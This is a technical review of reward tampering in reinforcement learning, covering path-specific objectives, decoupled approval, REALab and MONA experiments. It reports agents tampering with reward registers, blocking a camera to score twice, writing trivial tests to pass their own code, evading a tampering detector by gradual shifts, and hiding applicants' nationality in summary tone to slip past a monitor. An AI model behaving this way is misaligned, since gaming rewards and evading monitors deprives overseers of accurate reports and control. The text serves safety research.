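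Proposition 1 states that $G'$ admits no ICI on the delicate state and that the PSO equals, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ while the delicate state develops as it would have after $\bar a$. The definition of an ICI uses the same kind of nested counterfactual, but here the agent maximises it.

The proof has four steps:

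1. In $G'$, after the decision, a delicate variable has arrows only from earlier delicate variables. No directed path leads from $A_t$ to any of them, so by the path theorem there is no ICI on the delicate state.
2. The policy $\pi$ determines the later actions. The model is therefore an ordinary structural causal model, to which Pearl's definition applies.
3. In the rewritten model, the delicate variables receive the inputs they would have had under $\bar a$, so they take the values $Z_{\bar a}$ whichever action the agent chooses. All the other functions use these values and otherwise work as before. The total reward after action $a$ is then $\mathcal{U}_{\pi, Z_{\bar a}, a}$.
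4. Pearl's effect subtracts the total reward after $\bar a$. This amount is the same for every $a$, so it does not affect which action is best.

An engineer must look for incentives in the rewritten diagram $G'$, because an ICI concerns what an optimal agent gains, and an agent trained on the PSO is optimal in the model that $G'$ describes. The agent is generally not optimal in the true diagram $G$, because it passes up rewards that it could get through $Z$. The design would fail the path test in $G$, which keeps the dropped arrows and so contains the path $A_t \to Z_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$. $G$ is still useful for seeing what the agent could affect by accident. *MONA* (2025) likewise applies the path test to the objective of an agent that optimises one step at a time.

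### The two-action example

In the example where the agent can work or tamper, the register is the delicate variable and the task is robust. The reward is $S$ if the register is honest and 10 if it is overwritten. The table gives the value of $\mathcal{U}_{\pi, Z_{\bar a}, a}$ for each action under two defaults.

| Default action | Register used for scoring | Score for working | Score for tampering |
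|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | Overwritten | 10 | 10 |

With "work" as the default, the agent works. Tampering would overwrite the actual register, but the score would still be calculated from an untampered register and an unfinished task. With "tamper" as the default, both actions score 10, so the agent has no reason to do the task. Both designs pass the path test because neither reduced diagram has an arrow from the decision to the register. The certificate therefore does not show that the default was a good choice.

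The default matters only through its effect on the delicate state. A default of doing nothing would leave the task undone but the register unaltered, so it would produce the same scores as a default of "work". The designers need only an example of behaviour that leaves the register alone, not of good performance.

A default policy that sometimes tampers weakens the agent's motivation to work. If the default tampers half the time, working scores $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.5$ and tampering scores $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Working is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 1 to 0.5. In general, the advantage equals the probability that the default policy does not tamper.

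### Estimating the natural distribution

To use the method, designers first decide which variables are delicate, which may be ethically difficult. They then choose a default action and a policy for the later steps. Next, they estimate the natural distribution, the values the delicate variables would take under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Method | Estimate of the delicate state $n$ steps ahead | When it is suitable |
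|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ from the current state | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the delicate state changes by itself | They know how it usually develops |
| Fixed state | Use its present or initial value | They can record it and expect little change |

Suppose the delicate variable is a reward function that users correct every week. A policy baseline would simulate the corrections users would make if a trusted policy were running. A state baseline might use records of how such functions usually change over a few weeks. A fixed state would ignore future corrections, which does little harm over an hour but may matter over a year. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled method and regard the other two as heuristics.

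Finally, the designers check that the estimate does not depend, even indirectly, on the action it will help to score. If they estimated the register's state by reading it after the agent acted, tampering would again score 10. This would be ordinary reinforcement learning, which is equivalent to estimating the delicate state from what the agent actually does. The estimate should also not depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges would then not apply.

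The agent does not need to observe the whole delicate state. If part of it is hidden, the agent cannot calculate the PSO for itself, but designers who know the hidden part can calculate it during training.

### The barging example

Before testing the method on a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate it in a small environment where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream melts before it arrives. A person, whose position is the delicate state, blocks the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river.

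| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, episode ends | Reward of 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. The PSO agent uses a fixed state, so at each decision it scores the future as if the person will stay in the same place. While the person is on the path, it gives the short way a value of zero, even if it barges first, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen in the river for some other reason, the PSO agent takes the short way and gets 10.

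Barging and then taking the long way would also score 1, since these payoffs include no penalty for delay. The objective therefore gives the agent no reason to barge, but no reason to avoid it either. A small penalty for each step would make taking the long way from the start strictly better.

The table compares the standard agent with two PSO agents, one of which takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. The last column, which subtracts 11 for barging, represents what the designers care about. By assumption, they could not write this into the reward.

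| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average PSO score | Average reward with barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | $-1$ |
| PSO, no errors | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSO, 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The PSO agents earn far less of the written reward than the standard agent. This is intended, because the written reward omits the harm to the person. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the error-prone agent barges in during about 5 per cent of episodes. After such an accident, it usually takes the short way and finishes with $10 - 11 = -1$. An agent that still took the long way would finish with $1 - 11 = -10$. The PSO agent adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

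A penalty for barging would also have worked here, but only because the harm is so easy to describe.

### What experiments can and cannot measure

An effect is identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible experiments, together with the causal graph, determine its value. Pearl found that some path-specific effects are not identifiable, even if each variable has its own independent background factor, but he did not determine which ones are. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl did so in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

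A path-specific effect is not identifiable from experiments if some variable $R$ lies on a kept path from the cause to the outcome and also has a dropped path to the outcome. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness" because it has to behave as if the cause had one value along the first path and another value along the second. If there is no recanting witness and the background factors are independent, the effect is identifiable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the absence of a recanting witness as a requirement that each arrow out of the cause carry only one value.

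In a medical example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches, which doctors treat with antibiotics and painkillers respectively. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it must respond to AZT when it affects survival directly but stay as it would have been without AZT when it affects survival through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

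In a delicate MDP, the recanting witness is $S_2$. Its value depends on the first action when it influences the rewards and $S_3$, but it must take the value it would have had under the default when it influences $Z_3$. An objective with a one-step horizon would avoid the problem, since the default would then replace only the action's direct arrow into the delicate state.

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that give the same results in every experiment. In a version adapted to an agent, the decision is 0 or 1, and 0 is the default. The decision and one of three equally likely background conditions determine $S$, and the delicate variable $Z$ copies $S$. The reward is 1 if $S$ or $Z$ is 1, and otherwise a coin flip sets it to 0 or 1. The score for decision 1 uses the value $S$ would have under decision 1 and the value $Z$ would have under decision 0.

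| Background condition | Model 1: $S$ under 0 | Model 1: $S$ under 1 | Model 1: score | Model 2: $S$ under 0 | Model 2: $S$ under 1 | Model 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

In both models, $S$ is 1 two-thirds of the time under decision 0 and one-third of the time under decision 1. Each run of an experiment uses only one decision, so it can't show what $S$ would have been under the other decision in the same conditions. Decision 0 scores 5/6 (about 0.83) in both models. If decision 1 also carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent couldn't determine by experiment which decision is better, because decision 1 would score 0.9 in model 1 and about 0.73 in model 2.

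Designers can solve the problem in a simulator because they control the background conditions. They can run the default action, record the delicate state, restart with the same random numbers, and run the other action with the delicate state held at its recorded values.

Without a simulator, designers need stronger assumptions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports that even independent background factors are not enough to identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) also describes such effects as generally not identifiable without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) identifies an effect along a single path by assuming that certain variables in different hypothetical worlds are independent. In the example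 above, assuming that the values of $S$ under the two decisions are independent would give decision 1 a score of 8/9 in both models, but the true scores are 1 and 5/6. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can also be identified in linear models.

If the delicate state would not change at all under the default, designers already know its natural value and can set the state to that value in an experiment, which removes the difficulty. This is a large advantage where a fixed state is realistic.

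A poor estimate of the natural distribution can make an agent choose the wrong action, but the certificate still holds as long as the estimate does not depend on the action. Under that condition, no path leads from the action to the delicate values used for scoring.

### Earlier designs as special cases

In 2016, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* described a one-step version of the idea, which Chris Olah had suggested. In this version, an AI maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code of the program that determines the reward. Farquhar and colleagues extend this to many steps, where delicate and robust variables influence each other. They also show that later designs differ mainly in the natural distribution they use.

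| Design | Delicate state | Natural distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimisation | Implemented reward function | Its present value |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | A model of the original preferences |
| Counterfactual reward function | Implemented reward function | What it would be under a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | Mechanism that supplies the feedback | Its state after a separate choice from the agent's own policy |

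Current-RF optimisation uses a fixed state, since it scores the future with the reward function in force when the agent decides. Combining this with the reduced diagram from Proposition 1 gives the agent that ignores changes to its reward function. The reduced diagram removes the arrow $A_1 \to \Theta_2$. This breaks the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2$, which can give an agent that plans for changes a reason to preserve its reward function.

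Removing the arrow into the delicate state also protects against influence that current-RF optimisation alone would miss. Current-RF optimisation removes only the later reward function's direct effect on the reward, so it must assume that the function is private. Proposition 1 doesn't need this assumption, because the path-specific objective also uses the function's natural value to predict how anyone who can read the function will react. However, the designers then have to predict those hypothetical reactions as well as the reward.

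*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proposes the frozen preference model for systems that recommend posts and could earn more clicks by making their users more predictable. The designers train a separate model of each user's preferences, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, so its training data must not reflect changes in opinion caused by earlier posts. The paper suggests training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post by itself.

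Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use the same idea to make a learning process "uninfluenceable", so that the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. A weaker property, which they call "unriggable", requires only that the agent cannot change the expected result of the learning process.

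Their chess example shows why the weaker property, unriggability, is not enough. A coin flip determines whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing deliberately is easier than winning. The counterfactual method uses the reward function that would have applied without the swap, given the same coin flip, so the agent gains nothing by swapping and plays to win. If the designers instead flipped a fresh coin to choose the reward function, each would still have a probability of one half, but winning and losing would have the same expected reward.

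*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) introduces decoupled approval. A supervisor scores how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences, so the agent needs to optimise only one step at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score.

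Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that carrying out "tamper" adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. In ordinary training, the score is for the action the agent carries out, so working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers with probability $q$ receives an average of $1 + 10q$ when it asks about working and $10q$ when it asks about tampering, so working scores 1 higher for any value of $q$.

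Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training under the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount added, which depends on $a$ but not on $k$. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

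The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. This separate proof is useful because the natural distribution here comes from the agent's current policy, and the usual convergence results therefore do not automatically apply.

The assumption fails if tampering replaces the score with 10 instead of adding 10 to it. The average is then $(1 - q) + 10q$ for a query about working and $10q$ for a query about tampering, so working scores only $1 - q$ higher. An agent that rarely tampers still learns to work, but one that always tampers is like an agent whose default action is "tamper", and its feedback does not favor working.

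## Experiments with agents trained without the tampering incentive

The path test describes what an optimal agent could gain by tampering. Real agents are seldom optimal, and a learning algorithm may not pursue the objective in the diagram. Researchers have therefore trained agents in simulated worlds where tampering is possible and compared what the agents learn under different objectives. DeepMind ran the two main sets of experiments, on decoupled approval in 2020 and on a method called MONA in 2025.

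### REALab

In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that no action can affect, so the agent can't tamper with it no matter how strong its incentive is. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without this protection. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world and receives feedback only through "registers", which are physical objects in the same world.

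The usual register is a pair of blocks, a base and an offset block, and the number it stores is the distance between them along one axis. At each step, the feedback program positions the offset block to represent the current feedback, and the agent then reads the distance. Knocking the offset block corrupts one reading, but moving the base corrupts every later reading, because the program still positions the offset block relative to the base's original place. If the agent has dragged the base 20 units away from the offset block, a true feedback of 1 reads as 21.

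The researchers judge an agent by its true reward, which most agents never see. They count an episode as tampering if the reading differs from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. This measure doesn't distinguish deliberate tampering from an accidental collision with a block, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### The decoupled approval algorithm

In Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval, the agent carries out one action, $a$, and asks the supervisor about another, $k$, which it draws independently from the same policy. It reads the score after $a$ has taken effect, so $a$ may have corrupted it, but the agent uses the score only to adjust the probability of $k$. So if the agent throws a register while asking about an apple, the false score makes collecting the apple more likely. On average, the false scores favour no particular action,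 provided the corruption is the same for every query.

This condition excludes what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant might send its user a message that makes the user approve of such messages. Uesato and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings, and it does not hold exactly even in REALab. The guarantee also requires accurate approval, because the supervisor has to provide any foresight.

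The guarantee for policy-gradient training does not hold for Q-learning without a further correction. In the earlier case, the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10. The agent could tamper 90 per cent of the time in one training period and 10 per cent in another of equal length.

| Period | Average score when it asks about working | Average score when it asks about tampering |
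|---|---|---|
| Tampers 90% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| Tampers 10% of the time | 2 | 1 |

Working scores 1 more than tampering in both periods. But the agent draws its queries from the same policy as its actions, so 90 per cent of its queries about tampering come from the first period, when scores are inflated. Tampering therefore averages $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, while working averages $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. The correction gives more weight to rare queries so that both periods count equally. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5.

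Uesato and colleagues ran each version of Q-learning 100 times on a problem with these payoffs. With the correction, the agent favoured working in more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and in none when the feedback was on the action taken. The query has no causal influence on the corruption in any of the decoupled runs, so the uncorrected version would pass the path test. The uncorrected agent still learns to tamper because its changing policy affects both the query and the action, which makes them correlated over training.

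### Results in REALab

The main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a room with small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting the small apples first.

The supervisor is a neural network that the researchers trained on the same task with secure rewards. It is not designed to recognise or penalise tampering. The "approval" agents in the table also optimise the supervisor's score one step at a time, but they request the score for the action they carry out.

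| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, reads rewards from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

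The agent trained on secure rewards has no incentive to touch the registers, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is roughly how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampers at the same rate and loses about 7 per cent of the true reward. Decoupled Q-learning loses about 20 per cent and still tampers twice as often as the baseline. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values.

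Most of the reduction from 78 per cent comes from optimising one step at a time. The standard agent ignores the apples and heads straight for the registers. An approval agent collects apples and picks up a register only when its route takes it close to one, because reaching a register brings no approval in itself. Decoupling reduces the remaining incentive to tamper.

Each figure is an average of two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two runs, except for the standard agent, whose rates differed by 20 points. The difference between 18 and 6 per cent is therefore probably real, although two runs is a small sample.

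A second task, Seek-Avoid, provides little evidence that decoupling helps. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, but every approval agent did so in 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling. The supervisor in this task had learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep these agents from tampering. Under policy-gradient training, the ordinary approval agent also earned slightly more than the decoupled one (14.4 against 13.7).

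Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80 per cent of the supervisor's true reward in all 1,000, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35 per cent of the environments.

The approval agents in REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the agent never carried out, which is harder than judging what happened.

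### MONA and its causal analysis

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) also trains the agent one step at a time but does not decouple the feedback. *MONA* aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the reward and neither is sufficient alone. Disabling a sensor and later exploiting the blind spot is an example. In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

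$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps the overseer expects to be useful.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from each action through the following states to every later reward, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on all those states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the current action and have no path to one. The path theorem therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, including any incentive for tampering that would increase only later rewards.

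The agent still has incentives to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, so it may have reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as a program that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The analysis assumes that approval does not depend on the action's actual consequences. If the overseer waited to see the outcome before scoring the action, the diagram would need arrows from later states to the approval, which would restore the path from the action to the approval through those states.

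### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is the experiment closest to reward tampering. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It gets 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera's view, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The designers' intended reward, which the agent does not receive, gives 1 for the first box and $-1$ for any further box.

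The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that is optimal for the intended reward. Suppose the agent is four moves from delivering one box, and that blocking the camera and delivering both boxes would take twelve. An ordinary agent would get $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ for delivering one box and $2 - 0.12 = 1.88$ for delivering both, so it blocks the camera. A MONA agent scores only its next move and the approval for it, so it doesn't count the second reward. A move towards the hole leaves three moves of the intended plan and scores $-0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96$. A move towards the camera that the agent would have to reverse leaves five and scores $-0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94$.

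The researchers tested this first with value iteration, which calculates the best action exactly for a chosen planning horizon. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. They then trained neural networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, ten times for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data released with the original work:

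| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

An agent might avoid tampering only because it never discovers how to do it. To rule this out, one experiment started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training replaced the blocking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that changing the objective changes what the agent learns, not just which actions it tries.

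The quality of the approval affects how well the agent does the task. Random noise in the approval often made a one-step agent fail, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task.

A longer horizon is safe only if it is still too short for the agent to carry out the exploit. In a variant with translucent boxes, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, and the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system would not know the length of its shortest exploit.

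### Language models that write tests and assess loans

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In the programming environment, the agent first writes ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A separate model scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The tests are part of the reward channel because they determine the program's reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The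 same pattern held over ten runs of each method.

The base model was already good at these programming problems, so the researchers instructed it to write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this setup subtly affected learning.

The loan environment models evading a monitor rather than tampering with the reward. The model summarises a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary. By construction, the "correct" decision always agrees with nationality but agrees with the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and $-1$ for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

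The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the agent given ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor almost never detected a mention of nationality by either. The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were rejected in the biased data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

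The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still used tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The researchers also used the loan environment to test approval that depends on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions. Training one step at a time did not prevent this, because each step's reward now included the outcome.

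In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always returned to honest bidding, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### The price of short-sightedness

If the approval is the expected future reward under an expert's policy, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can therefore improve on imitation, but it will generally earn less measured reward than an agent trained on the whole episode. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first thought the move was a mistake, so they probably would not have approved it, and a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. Because the reward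 in Go is exactly right, losing such a move only makes the agent play worse, but when the reward is flawed, the same restriction rules out strategies that score well for bad reasons. *MONA* advised against using the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks its researchers considered limited.

An agent trained without the tampering incentive can still hack its reward, even with perfect optimisation. It can set up a later exploit by accident if the first step happens to bring a high reward on its own, and it then needs only a short horizon to use the exploit. The researchers give a small decision problem in which a one-step agent gets a reward of 91 and a two-step agent gets $-91$, so a longer horizon does not always bring more reward. They expect accidental exploits to be rarer and less dangerous than planned ones.

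### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The near-perfect result in Camera Dropbox depended on approval calculated from the intended reward, which designers of a real system would not have. Heath instead calculated approval as the difference between the estimates of two simple classifiers, one for the probability of the intended behaviour and the other for the probability of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

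This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. Longer training could improve performance or bring the hacking back. Heath's comparison of ordinary PPO and MONA relies on the original data, so it is not an independent replication.

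*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) takes an approach closer to current-RF optimisation, in which the agent scores the future with its present reward function. Before learning from an experience, the agent uses its current estimate of future reward to score the policies it would have with and without learning from it. It accepts the experience only if doing so does not lower the score. The method reduced reward hacking in several gridworlds and in modified versions of three simulated robot tasks. Because it relies on the agent's existing estimate, however, an agent whose estimate already favoured tampering could accept experiences that reinforce tampering, and one with a mistaken estimate could reject a legitimate correction.

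*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examined some of the same questions in language models that grade their own work. It tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. When a model's own grades determined its reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially in summarisation. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though models could remain overconfident. Unlike decoupled approval, which asks for feedback on another action, this method removes the grade from the reward entirely.

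A path-specific objective, which ignores an action's effects along chosen paths, can also remove useful influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) apply one to deception by removing the paths that give an agent reason to deceive. They note that an agent trained this way would not deceive a person who gives it feedback, but it also would not try to teach, persuade or coordinate with that person.

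### Tampering routes that nobody foresaw

In all the DeepMind experiments, the researchers knew how an agent could tamper and made it possible to do so. In REALab, they had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents never discovered tampering when the registers were too far away. A low tampering rate is therefore informative only if a comparison agent in the same environment learns to tamper.

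One comparison in Unlock Door shows that a defence against tampering can fail when the agent finds an unfamiliar method. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, penalised the standard agent whenever the detector's output indicated it, and ended the episode if the indication was strong. The detector had caught every tampering episode of a separate standard agent used for testing. But the agent trained against it learned to move back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, including 46 per cent of all episodes in which it didn't trigger the detector.

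Decoupled approval did not depend on recognising tampering, since its supervisor ignored the registers. The result therefore gives some reason to expect it to work against tampering methods that the supervisor has not thought of, as long as they affect all queries in roughly the same way. REALab cannot test methods that don't, because its two-block registers let an agent shift the feedback but not permanently raise it for one particular action, which is the kind of tampering that would break the guarantee. The agent also cannot change its own source code.

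Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a "valid but incomplete" test. They would be very wary of deploying a design that tampers in REALab, but they expect the real world to offer many more ways to tamper, so a design that passes could still fail once deployed.

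## Tampering as a side effect

An agent can alter its reward channel without having an incentive to. A certificate rules out the agent influencing the channel as a means to reward, but an action it takes for another reason may still change the channel. Because the certified agent gains nothing through the channel, it also has no reason to avoid such an action.

### A three-action example

Suppose the agent that can work or tamper gets a third option, "fast work", which completes the task better than ordinary work ($S = 1.2$ instead of 1) but overwrites the register as a by-product. For example, a program might run faster by using a block of memory that happens to include the register. The designers set the reward equal to $S$, regardless of the register's state. This rule passes the path test because no arrow leads from the register to the reward.

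| Action | Register | Reward ($S$) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Honest | 1 |
| Fast work | Overwritten | 1.2 |
| Tamper | Overwritten | 0 |

The optimal agent chooses fast work and overwrites the register every time. To test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI), we keep the decision at "fast work" but give the register the state it would have had under ordinary work. The reward stays at 1.2, so there is no ICI. Carey notes that the definition doesn't cover side effects, even when every optimal policy has them, as in this example.

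A path-specific objective leads to the same choice. With "work" as the default, it scores each action as if the register had not been overwritten, which again gives 1, 1.2 and 0. The agent would still overwrite the register if doing so gave a task score of only 1.001 instead of 1.2.

Overwriting the register does not lower this agent's reward, but it could still cause harm if engineers use the register to monitor the agent or to calculate rewards for the next agent they train.

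Side effects can also change the people whose judgements supply the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI system that can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and the system scores every step by his initial preferences. Those preferences value each exposure at 100, so the optimal system exposes him at every step, and he never recovers. His later state of mind does not affect the reward, so the system has no ICI on it. Carroll and colleagues call this outcome "reward lock-in" and attribute it to an influence incentive, so their concept of an influence incentive is broader than the ICI.

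### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

The agent that chooses fast work is not trying to affect the register in any sense. But Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that an agent without an ICI can still behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. Their argument concerns the recommender that is rewarded for the clicks users would have made with their original opinions.

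Their example is an algorithm that chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game and earns reward when the player spends money. If a stronger opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon was decisive and buy it. Let $R_0$ be the player's original ranking of the weapons and $R$ the ranking after the match. To remove the incentive to manipulate the ranking, the designers reward the algorithm for what the player would have spent if $R$ had stayed at $R_0$, with everything else unchanged.

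"Everything else" includes $K$, what the player learns about how to play. In the first version of the example, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same. With the original ranking restored, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

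In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. The player now learns to use whichever weapon the opponent carried, so $K$ changes together with $R$. Suppose the longsword costs 2 and the mace 10. The algorithm's data contain only two kinds of match, and two models of spending fit them equally well.

| | Opponent with longsword | Opponent with mace |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking after the match ($R$) | Weapons equal | Mace better |
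| Skill learned ($K$) | Sword | Mace |
| Actual spending | 2 | 10 |
| Predicted spending under the original ranking, if spending depends on $R$ | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted spending under the original ranking, if spending depends on $K$ | 2 | 10 |

The counterfactual objective requires a prediction for a player who has learned to use the mace but still thinks the weapons are equal, and the data contains no such player. An algorithm that has learned the first model no longer has an incentive to choose the mace opponent. An algorithm that has learned the second uses skill as a proxy for the ranking, so it keeps choosing the mace opponent despite the change in objective.

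Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever $R$ and $K$ have mutual information, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other. In the data, the skills that typically follow a manipulative match correlate with high spending. Fixing the ranking may weaken this correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear.

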